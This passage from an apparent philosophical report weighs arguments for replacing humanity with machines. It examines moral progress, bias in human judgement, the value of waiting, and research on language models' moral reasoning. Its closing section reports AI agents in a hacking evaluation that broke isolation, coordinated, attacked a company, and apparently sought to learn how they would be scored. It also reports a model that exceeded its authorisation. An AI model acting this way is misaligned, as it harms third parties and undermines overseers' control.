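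The second explanation is more hopeful, because conditions that favour correction might last, but some earlier corrections were reversed. Slavery died out in medieval England, and a few centuries later English merchants were among the world's leading slave traders. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Nobody can rerun history to see how often abolition would happen, so MacAskill's claim is a judgement about probabilities. The long delay and the reversals at least show that people do not correct moral errors automatically.

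### Murder and war

The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated from court and coroners' records that about 30 to 40 people in every 100,000 died by homicide each year in late medieval Europe. By the late twentieth century the figure was about one. Better medicine explains some of the decline, since many medieval victims died of wounds that a surgeon could now treat, and so does the fact that states became better at catching killers. But attitudes changed too. In 1804 the American vice-president Aaron Burr killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over an insult, which would be unthinkable for a vice-president today.

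This is hard to reconcile with Dietrich's pessimism about what upbringing and institutions can do. Evolution cannot have fundamentally changed Europeans in 600 years, so the same human nature is compatible with very different amounts of killing. Dietrich could reply that killing can only be reduced to some level above zero, but he would then need to show that people have nearly reached that level. The world as a whole is not close to it. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that 458,000 people died by homicide in 2021, or 5.8 in every 100,000, several times the rate in the safest countries.

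Researchers disagree much more about war. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of nearly every kind had declined. Deaths in battle, for example, fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people in 1950, during the Korean War, to less than one in the early 2000s.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb replied in 2016 that wars vary too much in size for such a trend to mean much. A few enormous wars cause most of the deaths, so an average taken over a period without one will be far too low. Using records of wars over 2,000 years, they estimated that the true average is at least three times the recorded average. They also found that the gaps between the largest wars looked random. If people had become no more peaceful, and a war on the scale of the Second World War had a 1 per cent chance of starting in any year, the chance of 80 years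 without one would be 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or about 45 per cent.

Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion in 2018 from a study of wars between states since 1823. He calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could confidently call it a trend. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), found that countries started conflicts less often after the Cold War, but that wars, once begun, were no less likely than before to become very deadly. The record is therefore too short to tell whether Pinker is right.

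Recent years have been worse. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's press release *UCDP* reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records begin in 1946. According to bianet's *Devletler arası çatışmalar 1946’dan bu yana en yüksek seviyede*, organised violence killed at least 244,600 people in 2025, fewer than in 2022. The Oslo institute PRIO ranks 2025 as the third deadliest year since 1989, although NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* called the toll the highest since the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

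About 76,500 of the dead were victims of one-sided violence, in which governments or armed groups kill civilians who are not fighting back. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports that this was more than five times the number in 2024. About 14,500 others died in conflicts between non-state groups, which leaves roughly 154,000 deaths in conflicts involving states, or nearly two per 100,000 people. That rate is well above the one Pinker described for the early 2000s but less than a tenth of the rate in 1950.

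Even a lasting decline in war would by itself be weak evidence of better moral judgement, because governments may avoid large wars mainly out of fear of nuclear weapons.

### Slavery and farmed animals today

The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated in 2022 that 49.6 million people, about one in every 160 alive, were living in modern slavery in 2021. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. In the United States in 1860, about one person in eight was legally a slave. The 2021 and 1860 figures measure different things, since few historical counts of slaves included forced wives. No government now openly defends slavery, but conduct has improved much less than institutions and stated beliefs.

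By contrast, the treatment of animals has worsened. According to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten times as many as in 1961. The human population has grown less than threefold in that time. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated that fish farms killed 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019. Some institutions have improved. The European Union, for example, banned the barest cages for hens in 2012. But such laws have not stopped the number of animals killed from growing.

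Factory farming is awkward for Buchanan and Powell, because the richest and safest societies in history built the factory farms. It is also awkward for Huemer if animals matter as much as many philosophers think. It brings back the problem of circularity too, because people cannot judge whether humanity's record has improved overall without first deciding how much animal suffering matters, and they may be getting that question wrong. Someone who thinks a chicken's suffering hardly matters will see improvement on most fronts, while someone who thinks it matters a great deal may conclude that the record has become worse since 1961.

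### The illusion of moral decline

Most people believe that morality is getting worse. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected surveys from the United States and 59 other countries for a paper published in *Nature* in 2023. On 84 per cent of the American questions about moral change asked between 1949 and 2019, most participants said that morality had declined. People of different ages and political views shared this belief.

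Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at survey questions, repeated over many years, about how people were behaving at the time, such as whether others had treated respondents with respect the day before. The answers hardly changed, although they should have become steadily worse if morality had been declining for decades. In laboratory games where participants choose between helping a group and keeping money for themselves, cooperation among Americans had risen by about 8 percentage points since the 1950s, while people guessed that it had fallen.

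Their explanation is that people hear more about bad behaviour than good, and that the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones. The present therefore looks bad and the past looks better than it was. Consistent with this explanation, people saw less decline when asked about those they knew personally, or about the time before they were born.

These surveys cover everyday decency over a few decades. They do not measure war or factory farming, and finding no decline does not show progress. People's standards may also have shifted, so the same answer may now describe different behaviour. But the findings are a reason to be cautious about any argument for replacing humanity that starts from a feeling that humanity is getting worse. Dietrich and Benatar do not rely on that feeling, because they appeal to specific harms.

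### Correction after the harm

Abolition shows that people can correct a terrible moral error without help from wiser beings. Woolman, Equiano and their allies were human, and so were the members of Parliament they eventually persuaded. A critic who says that humanity needs an outside judge to point out its mistakes has to explain why abolition happened without one.

But confidence did not reliably indicate who was right. Kitcher notes that the New England minister Cotton Mather thought acquiring slaves was a duty, and Locke was sure that atheists deserved no tolerance. The Americans who recognized that slavery was wrong often kept other prejudices that their grandchildren found shocking. Each correction implies an earlier error, so a long series of corrections supports Evan Williams's suspicion that the present generation is also making moral errors.

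The corrections also came too late for most of the victims. Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound across the Atlantic, and most of them died in slavery or on the way to it. Those still alive could benefit from abolition because some enslaved people had survived to describe what had happened to them and to fight against it. Farmed animals suffer visibly but cannot describe their treatment or fight to end it, which may be one reason why progress for them has been so slow.

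In the imagined case that opened this report, people who came to regret stopping births could reverse the decision only while some of them could still have children, unless they had stored embryos and the means to bring them to term. If births stopped everywhere at once, the youngest women would reach the end of their fertile years in less than 50 years. Forty-six years passed between the founding of the London committee and the act that ended slavery in most of the British Empire.

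## What follows if human judgement is unreliable

Suppose people judge moral questions badly and are slow to correct their mistakes. If that is enough to discredit the judgement that the end of humanity would be a loss, it also discredits the judgement that humanity is not worth preserving. Dietrich, Benatar and Shiller, who defend the second judgement, are human too, and have the same kind of brain and the same evolutionary history as their opponents.

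### A doubt that covers both verdicts

Like Evan Williams's argument from history, the critic's evidence depends on human moral judgement. Someone who distrusted every human moral belief could no longer condemn slavery or factory farming, or call humanity's record bad.

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, the philosopher Katia Vavova identifies a problem with arguments that try to discredit moral beliefs by explaining where they came from, chiefly Street's evolutionary argument. People who argue this way may want others to give up any belief they cannot independently show to be true, but almost no belief could survive this, not even one based on eyesight. Or they may want others to give up a belief once there is good reason to think it mistaken. Vavova finds this much more plausible, but it means that the doubter has to produce evidence of error.

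It is hard to show that people's moral beliefs are mistaken without relying on other moral beliefs. For example, evolution may have made people suspicious of anyone who looks different. This seems to be a case where it led them away from the moral truth, but only if racism is wrong. Vavova argues in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* that if people may rely on some moral beliefs, such as the belief that pain is bad, they can use them to correct their other moral beliefs, but if they may not rely on any, they cannot tell that they have gone wrong. She compares the second situation to having to say whether two sealed boxes hold the same sort of thing without being allowed to learn anything about what is in either.

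Vavova does not claim to have shown that people's moral beliefs are true. But a critic of humanity faces the same dilemma. If the critic may rely on the belief that slavery was wrong, so may everyone else, and they can use it to look for other mistakes they are making.

In *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2024) replies that people can learn that they are bad judges of a subject without knowing anything about the subject itself. Suppose someone had chosen your moral beliefs by spinning a roulette wheel with a different moral code in each pocket. If the codes largely contradict one another, most of them must contain many false beliefs, so yours probably does too. Koon thinks evolution was similar, because small changes in our ancestors' circumstances could have given us very different instincts. Chimpanzees, for example, are far more violent than their close relatives the bonobos.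 One explanation is that chimpanzees competed with gorillas for food, while bonobos lived across the Congo River, where there were no gorillas.

This is a serious reply to Vavova, since anyone who learned that a roulette wheel had determined their morals would have good reason to doubt them. But it does not help people who want to replace humanity. Like Street's, Koon's argument is aimed at moral realists, and it would require them to suspend all their moral beliefs. They could no longer say that humanity deserved to survive, that cruelty was bad, or that happy machines would be an improvement.

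Koon makes a partial exception for a few instincts, such as the tendency to see one's own pain as bad. Evolution would have favoured these in almost any circumstances, so they owe much less to chance. This suggests a critic might do better to trust people's simplest moral judgements and doubt only the more complicated ones.

### Simple judgements and hard ones

It is easy to see that setting fire to a cat is cruel, and most people who say so have nothing to gain. It is much harder to judge how much humanity is worth, and the people judging have a stake in the answer. A critic can therefore distrust people's claim that humanity must survive while still trusting their condemnation of cruelty.

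Vavova's work supports this reply. Her rule of thumb, the "Inverse Rule of Debunking", is that the more ambitious a debunking argument is, the weaker it is likely to be. An argument that casts doubt on nearly everything leaves people with too few beliefs to judge whether the argument is any good. She gives an example of justified doubt from hiring. Studies have found that employers prefer applicants with stereotypically white names, such as Emily, to those with stereotypically black names, such as Lakisha, even when their CVs are otherwise identical. An employer who learns this has good reason to distrust her preference for Emily. She can do so without doubting her other moral beliefs, including her belief that race should not matter, which helps her see that something has gone wrong.

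The critic's own conclusion, however, is a complex judgement. It requires weighing all the suffering people will cause against everything of value in their lives. If machines are to take over, it also requires settling disputed questions in population ethics. The critic has no special advantage in doing either.

Nobody has run an equivalent of the CV studies, comparing people's verdicts on humanity with their verdicts on a species that differed only in not being their own. The closest is Schubert and colleagues' zebra experiment, in which people were less likely to find extinction uniquely bad when it happened to humans than when it happened to zebras. It is still reasonable to suspect a bias that nobody has measured, because people have so often judged in their own favour.

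Even if a bias were proven, that would not show that the opposite verdict was right. If an employer with identical CVs from Emily and Lakisha stops trusting her preference for Emily, she still has no reason to think Lakisha is the better candidate.

### What an unreliable verdict is worth

Suppose you have no idea whether replacing humanity would be a loss, so you put the chance at 50 per cent. If a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time says it would be a loss, that verdict should raise your estimate to 60 per cent. To see why, imagine 200 cases that look the same to you, where replacement would be a loss in 100 and no loss in the other 100. The judge will correctly say "loss" in 60 cases and wrongly say it in 40, so 60 of the 100 cases the judge calls a loss are losses.

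If the judge is right only half the time, your estimate should stay at 50 per cent. It should fall only if the judge is worse than chance. If a judge who is right 40 per cent of the time says "loss", your estimate should fall to 40 per cent.

Someone convinced by Frick's or Scheffler's arguments might instead start with an estimate of 80 per cent that humanity's extinction would be a loss, before asking anyone else. If other people's verdict is no better than a coin toss, hearing it should leave that estimate at 80 per cent. So if human opinion is that unreliable, we have reason to disregard it and believe whatever the other evidence supports.

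People would be worse than chance here only if they said "loss" more often when it is false than when it is true, and it is hard to see why they would. A critic might point out that people have often been wrong about outsiders when they profited from the mistake, but saying "loss" often when it is false is not enough to make them worse than chance.

Bias is a more likely problem. Suppose a judge who loves humanity says "loss" in 95 of the 100 cases where it is true and in 90 of the 100 where it is false. Only 95 of the 185 "loss" verdicts are correct, so hearing one should raise your estimate that the verdict is true only from 50 to about 51 per cent. This supports the critic's claim that such verdicts are worth very little.

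The same judge's opinion matters much more on the rare occasions when it is "no loss". The judge says this in only five of the cases where replacement would be a loss and in ten where it would not, so hearing it should cut your estimate to about 33 per cent. Similarly, you learn little from a proud father's praise of his son's singing, but if he says the boy can't sing, he is probably right.

Successionists such as Page and Sutton may be biased towards AI because they have built their careers on computing, so their verdict may be weak evidence even though a human biased towards humanity would be unlikely to give it. Suppose a judge biased towards AI says "no loss" in 95 of 100 cases where it is true and in 90 of 100 where it is false. If you start out 50 per cent confident that replacing humanity would be a loss, hearing that verdict should lower your estimate only to about 49 per cent. The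 verdict is harder to dismiss in this way when it comes from a philosopher with nothing to gain from AI.

Asking more people helps only if they judge independently. If ten judges with the bias towards humanity decided separately and all said "loss", your estimate should rise to about 63 per cent. But people probably share this bias, in which case you learn little more from ten verdicts than from one. The same is true of ten AI researchers who share a bias towards succession.

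All these error rates are invented. Real ones cannot be estimated from the experiments on moral judgement, because the experiments show that people's verdicts are unstable but not which verdicts are correct.

### When one choice is permanent

People who are unsure whether replacing humanity would be a loss still have to decide what to do. Waiting has option value, because replacement would be permanent, or nearly so, and a society that declines to do it this century may still be able to do it in the next.

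Suppose replacing humanity is equally likely to be good or bad, and is worth +10 if good and −10 if bad, while keeping humanity is worth 0. Replacing humanity now is then also worth 0 on average. But people could instead wait, study the question and act on their conclusion. The delay would reduce the value of a good replacement to +9, while a bad one would still be worth −10.

Let *q* be the chance that the later verdict is correct. If replacement would be good, people will recognise this with probability *q* and gain 9. If it would be bad, they will wrongly go ahead with probability 1 − *q* and lose 10. Otherwise they will keep humanity and get 0. Since replacement is equally likely to be good or bad, waiting and then following the verdict is worth

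½ × 9*q* − ½ × 10(1 − *q*) = 9.5*q* − 5.

| Accuracy of the later verdict | Value of waiting and following it |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 |
| 60% | 0.7 |
| 80% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 4.5 |

Waiting is better than replacing humanity now only when *q* is above about 53 per cent, so later judgement must be better than chance. A critic who thinks human judgement is and always will be no better than chance can reject this argument for waiting, but has no argument for replacing humanity now either, because on these figures doing so is a gamble with an average value of 0. If people knew that their later verdict would be no better than chance, they could ignore it and keep humanity, which is also worth 0.

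People may already judge better than chance. If their verdict now were right 60 per cent of the time, acting on it would be worth 1 on average. A single later decision would then have to be right more than about 63 per cent of the time to justify the delay. In practice the choice is less stark, because people can reconsider a decision against replacement but cannot undo a replacement.

The value of waiting for a judge's verdict depends on which mistakes the judge makes, as well as how many. The judge who loves humanity is right only 52.5 per cent of the time, which would be just too low to justify waiting if both kinds of mistake were equally common. Yet waiting for this judge's verdict is worth about +0.2, while waiting for an equally accurate judge with the opposite bias is worth about −0.2. This is because, after the delay, a bad replacement does slightly more harm than a good one does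 good, so a judge who approves very few replacements is better. The drawback is that the judge who loves humanity would reject nine out of ten good replacements.

### Ord's long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very long period of waiting. The post *what is existential security* lists the three phases of his plan. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of a catastrophe destroying its long-term potential is low and stays low. A "long reflection" would follow, in which people would work out what kind of future is best. They would set out to achieve humanity's potential only after that.

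Security has to come first because even a small yearly risk adds up. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years of reflection. At 0.001 per cent a year, the chance would be about 99 per cent. Ord thinks people need to be confident enough of the general direction before they take any step they cannot undo, but they don't have to answer every moral question before they do anything.

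Ord also has a low opinion of humanity's present judgement. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he writes that its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all", and lags dangerously behind its power. He concludes that people should protect humanity while they become wiser. A critic could share his low opinion of humanity's present judgement but doubt that people can become wiser.

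More reflection may not make people's judgement more accurate. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge* warns that if people start with judgements that evolution and culture have slanted towards their own group, making their beliefs fit together may only refine the bias. A thousand years of discussion among people who all favour humanity could produce a sophisticated defence of what they wanted to believe at the start. To avoid this, they would have to test their conclusions against judgements that the bias is unlikely to affect, such as that pain is bad for anyone who feels it.

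### The costs of waiting

In the example above, delay reduced the benefit very little. If a good replacement would later be worth *g* instead of 9, waiting beats replacing humanity now only when *q* is greater than 10/(10 + *g*). Later judgement would have to be right more than 67 per cent of the time if the delay lost half of the benefit, and more than 91 per cent if it lost nine-tenths.

People who want to fill the universe with happy minds should think they would lose little by waiting. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, and calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. So a utilitarian should be willing to wait a very long time if waiting made a disastrous replacement even slightly less likely.

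Preserving humanity looks worse to people whose main concern is the harm it does now. At the present rate, people would slaughter another eight trillion land animals for food in the next century. But that is mainly a reason to reform farming quickly.

A more serious danger is lock-in. People might use the extra time to make their own errors permanent, for instance by building machines that enforced today's values for ever. Suppose lock-in has a value of −10, the same as a bad replacement. Waiting then stops being worthwhile once the chance of lock-in exceeds about 21 per cent if later judgement would be right 80 per cent of the time, or about 7 per cent if it would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

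The critic could use these figures to argue for replacing humanity before it does something worse. But replacement could make human errors permanent, because people would have to use the same poor judgement to choose the machines. It would be safer to prevent anyone, human or machine, from making their values permanent. Bentham's Bulldog already demands this of the machines he would hand power to.

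Each generation might also leave the question to the next, so that no one ever decides. People would then lose the benefit of waiting, but with the example's figures they would be no worse off than if they had replaced humanity at once.

### The reversal test

People who want to wait may simply dislike change. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check for status quo bias, which it defines as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One example is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and only 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with unreliable service,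 58 per cent chose to keep it, and only 6 per cent chose the more reliable service.

The reversal test applies to things that can increase or decrease by degrees. Someone who thinks that an increase and a decrease would both be bad should explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord mainly discuss human intelligence. Many people oppose raising it, even by safe methods, but few of them would want to lower it.

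This test is hard to apply to replacement because humanity either continues or does not. One could apply it to the number of human beings instead. Someone who opposes a fall from eight billion people to none might also oppose a rise to 80 billion without thinking that eight billion is the ideal number. She might welcome a fall to six billion and think only that the best number lies somewhere between none and 80 billion. Bostrom and Ord accept that their test gives a less definite answer when the change is very large. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the test's burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise.

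A successionist could reverse the roles and imagine a planet where happy machines have lived for thousands of years, and where someone proposes to let them die out gradually so that humans can take their place. People who objected both to this and to replacing humans with machines would seem to favour whoever was there already. That would not have embarrassed Cohen, who openly defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that exist.

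Bostrom and Ord's definition covers only inappropriate preferences for the status quo, so it does not settle whether Cohen's preference is a mistake. They discuss an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90 per cent refused to swap. They accept that the students may have grown fond of what they had, which would not be irrational. But they add that someone making an ethical judgement must do more than report what they like. Cohen could reply that he was doing more, because he thought existing things deserved to be cherished.

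Bostrom and Ord also describe a "double reversal test". In their example, a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, but a safe gene therapy can raise intelligence just enough to compensate. People would surely be right to take the therapy. Years later, the poison begins to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were originally. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that people would have had good reason to take the therapy even without the poison.

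In a similar story about machines, a disease halves the number of human births, and people create conscious machines to make up the difference. Later the disease disappears and births recover. Few people would then want to destroy the machines, which suggests that it would have been good to create them even without the disease. Part of this reluctance might come from a duty not to kill existing beings, and Bostrom and Ord leave such duties aside because they compare only consequences. Even if the story is convincing, it supports adding machines to a world with people in it, not removing the people.

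People who prefer to wait can also answer the simpler reversal test. Bostrom and Ord answer the objection that change is risky by arguing that uncertainty alone does not favour the status quo, since things may turn out better than expected as well as worse. That is a good reply to someone who wants to rule out change for ever. But waiting can be worth more than either replacing humanity now or never replacing it, as in the example above when later judgement is good enough. Someone who prefers to wait therefore doesn't have to claim that the present state of things is best, but she does have to say what she hopes to learn and how it could change her mind. If nothing could change her mind, she needs a different argument for keeping humanity, such as Frick's or Cohen's.

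## Whether machines would judge better

Waiting is worthwhile only if better judgement becomes available, and advocates of handoff expect machines to provide it. Dietrich and Bentham's Bulldog both think engineers could make machines more virtuous than evolution made people.

Evolution inclines people to favour their relatives, and a machine has none. But evolution also gave people sympathy, so a machine free of evolution's influence would start without that too. It would have to get its moral dispositions elsewhere, and today's machines got theirs from people.

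### Where a model's values come from

The leading AI systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word in passages from an enormous collection of human writing. In this first stage of training, the program compares each prediction with the actual word and adjusts itself slightly, billions of times over. Developers don't set out to teach it ethics at this stage, but the collection includes sermons, court judgments, novels and insults, and a program that can continue all of these has learned a good deal about what people praise and condemn.

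Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further to be a useful assistant. Human raters compare answers to the same question, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. Some companies also write down principles and train the model to follow them. Anthropic's document, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, says that if there is a true, universal ethics, the company hopes Claude will be "a good agent according to this true ethics". If there is none, Claude should follow whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions developed in ways people endorsed. Failing that, it should follow ideals such as honesty and harmlessness, refined by reflection. Anthropic is aiming for something better than present opinion, but people wrote the document and decide whether the training has worked.

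Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, write that researchers once expected to need a moral theory written out in code, or some way to work out values from people's choices. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, an older essay in The New Atlantis, argued that programmers could not guarantee ethical behaviour without first solving all of ethics. Language models have learned to discuss moral problems sensibly although no one has solved ethics. This does not refute the essay's argument, because learning from examples does not guarantee ethical behaviour.

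A machine that learns from examples also depends on the people who supply them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early system called MedEthEx, which a medical ethicist trained by judging how a doctor should respond in various situations. The system could only approximate that ethicist's advice, and it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Language models learn from millions of people who disagree, so their moral judgements depend on which opinions are common in the training text, what raters like and what the company building the model wants.

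Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) write in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use in their training text. A model trained only on what educated Romans wrote would probably have defended slavery. Today's models learn mostly from Western sources (PsyPost, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*), so they may inherit Western assumptions more than those of other societies.

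Models can also exaggerate the preferences they inherit from people. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* presented models with accidents in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. On a scale where 0 means no preference, people's preference for saving humans over pets was 0.6, while most models in OpenAI's GPT-4o family scored 0.9. The models' preference for saving people who obey the law was also twice as strong as the human one, but their preference for saving the young was weaker. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but their results show that a machine won't necessarily be neutral between humans and other beings just because it isn't human.

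A machine might also lack something people need to judge well. Bentham's Bulldog considers the worry that an AI unable to feel pain could not see why pain is bad. He replies that models trained on human writing will probably pick up the judgement anyway, and that current ones already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. This is plausible, but the machine would then be relying on human moral judgement, which is unreliable according to the case for handoff.

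A model's answer that humanity should be preserved adds little to human opinion, because most people think so and the model learned from them. The opposite answer may reflect something people missed, but it may also repeat the views of successionists or result from training that went wrong.

### Advice that people prefer

Several experiments have found that people like the moral advice of language models. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong, without telling them who had written each one. The participants rated explanations by OpenAI's GPT-4 above those by people. However, the human explanations were written by undergraduates, and participants saw only ten pairs. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral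 Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to the style of the model's writing.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared AI with a stronger human opponent. In the first study, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those by other participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may partly explain its higher ratings.

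Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns used in the earlier study. To avoid this problem with GPT-4, they used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release in March 2023. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could copy his style. Their 187 participants were business students, people recruited online, and academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. When participants had to choose between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's, they found GPT-4's more useful 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose GPT-4's 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made such comparisons, and the result could easily be due to chance.

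None of these experiments could show that the advice was correct. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said it seemed "wrongheaded" to assume that people casually rating answers online are more reliable than Appiah, who had thought about them at length. Terwiesch acknowledged in the same article that it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's advice from how the model presents it.

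Someone who thinks human moral judgement is poor cannot easily use the ratings as evidence that machines would judge better, because people's preference for a machine's advice is itself a human moral judgement. If people judge well enough for that preference to count, there is less need to hand their decisions to a machine.

### Answers that change with the question

Researchers have also tested models the way psychologists test people, by changing details that should not affect the verdict. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about what models consider right cannot be upheld.

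Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models directly with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all four. In the first study, the models and 285 Americans considered 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine were choices between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

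In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. This tendency, called omission bias, is common in humans too. On the other problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but almost only when altruism meant carrying on as before. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a job that someone hates but that helps many people. Human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required a change. The models also chose it about half the time when it required a change, but about 99 per cent of the time when it didn't.

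In a second study, with 474 people, most models showed another bias. They tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so a model might advise against leaving a meeting to help a roommate and also against staying. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday problems from an internet forum. Reversing the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the models' answers by an average of 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model.

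Cheung and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot was strongly biased, while a version without fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments were not. The biases, which people themselves hardly show, therefore probably came from efforts to make the model behave as its makers and users wanted, rather than from the text it had learned from.

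If fine-tuning caused the biases, developers may be able to remove them by changing it, whereas philosophers with years of training are still influenced by the order of questions. This gives some support to advocates of handoff. But someone has to notice a bias before removing it, and a consistency test would miss some errors, because a model could answer every version of a question in the same way and still be wrong every time.

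### Considerations, reasons and choices

Newer models do better on harder tests, although researchers disagree about how much this means. For one such test, MoReBench, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each moral dilemma should include. An automated judge checks a model's analysis against the list. Strong models typically covered 60 to 75 per cent of the points.

Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair because the philosophers had written lists and the models essays, so they asked models to write lists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. All three companies have since produced newer models. In a wider comparison of 11 models, on dilemmas chosen to favour the humans, 5,748 points appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542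 only in the philosophers' lists.

This is good evidence that models can identify what matters in a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they are wise. Almost half of the models' additional points concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the problem, such as linking the reasons to the conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, the models and philosophers were about equal. Much smaller and older models did nearly as well, covering 81 to 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, so the task evidently doesn't require much judgement.

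Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44 per cent of the philosophers' points that it considered too specific, and had another model review the changes. The average score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. The rewriting may well have made the test fairer, since the test's rules call for general points. But the models that set the new standard were among those graded against it, which is a concern when the question is whether machines can be trusted to judge.

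Zhu and Lazar do not claim to have shown that the models weigh considerations well in messier situations, and their study included no essays by philosophers for comparison. They cite another 2026 study, by Shaw and colleagues, in which irrelevant emotional details changed models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. People seem less easily swayed in at least one respect, since unrelated disgust has little or no effect on their moral judgements.

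*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the reasons that 13 models gave for their choices, using a psychological theory in which people progress from fear of punishment, through respect for convention, to principles such as justice. Few people reach the highest stages, but models of all sizes overwhelmingly used the language of those stages. Some models' reasons did not match their choices. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that training teaches models how mature moral reasoning sounds, though its evidence is correlational.

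Some philosophers reserve the term "moral competence" for beings that can care about others and be responsible for what they do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models lack competence in that sense. This might not matter to someone deciding whether to follow a model's advice, provided the advice was good, but it matters much more when the model is going to act.

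### Good answers and bad conduct

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, models that act on their own to complete a task, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They were among about 1,200 that were supposed to be working in isolation but had been communicating with one another. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test would be scored. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended, according to its technical report.

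In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These failures of conduct do not show that the models would give bad moral advice. Most language models would probably condemn the attack if someone described it and asked for an opinion. Milgram's volunteers also did things that people outside the experiment said they would refuse to do. In a model, the gap between advice and conduct may arise because developers train it both to give advice that raters approve of and to complete tasks that earn a high score. Learning to give approved advice does not necessarily restrain the model when it is completing a task.

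That gap is as serious for a handoff as bad judgement would be. Bentham's Bulldog wants machines in charge partly because people fail to act on what they believe, so machines that failed in the same way would be no improvement. Copying makes the danger greater, because copies of one model are likely to share its faults, while twelve hundred human strangers would differ in character.

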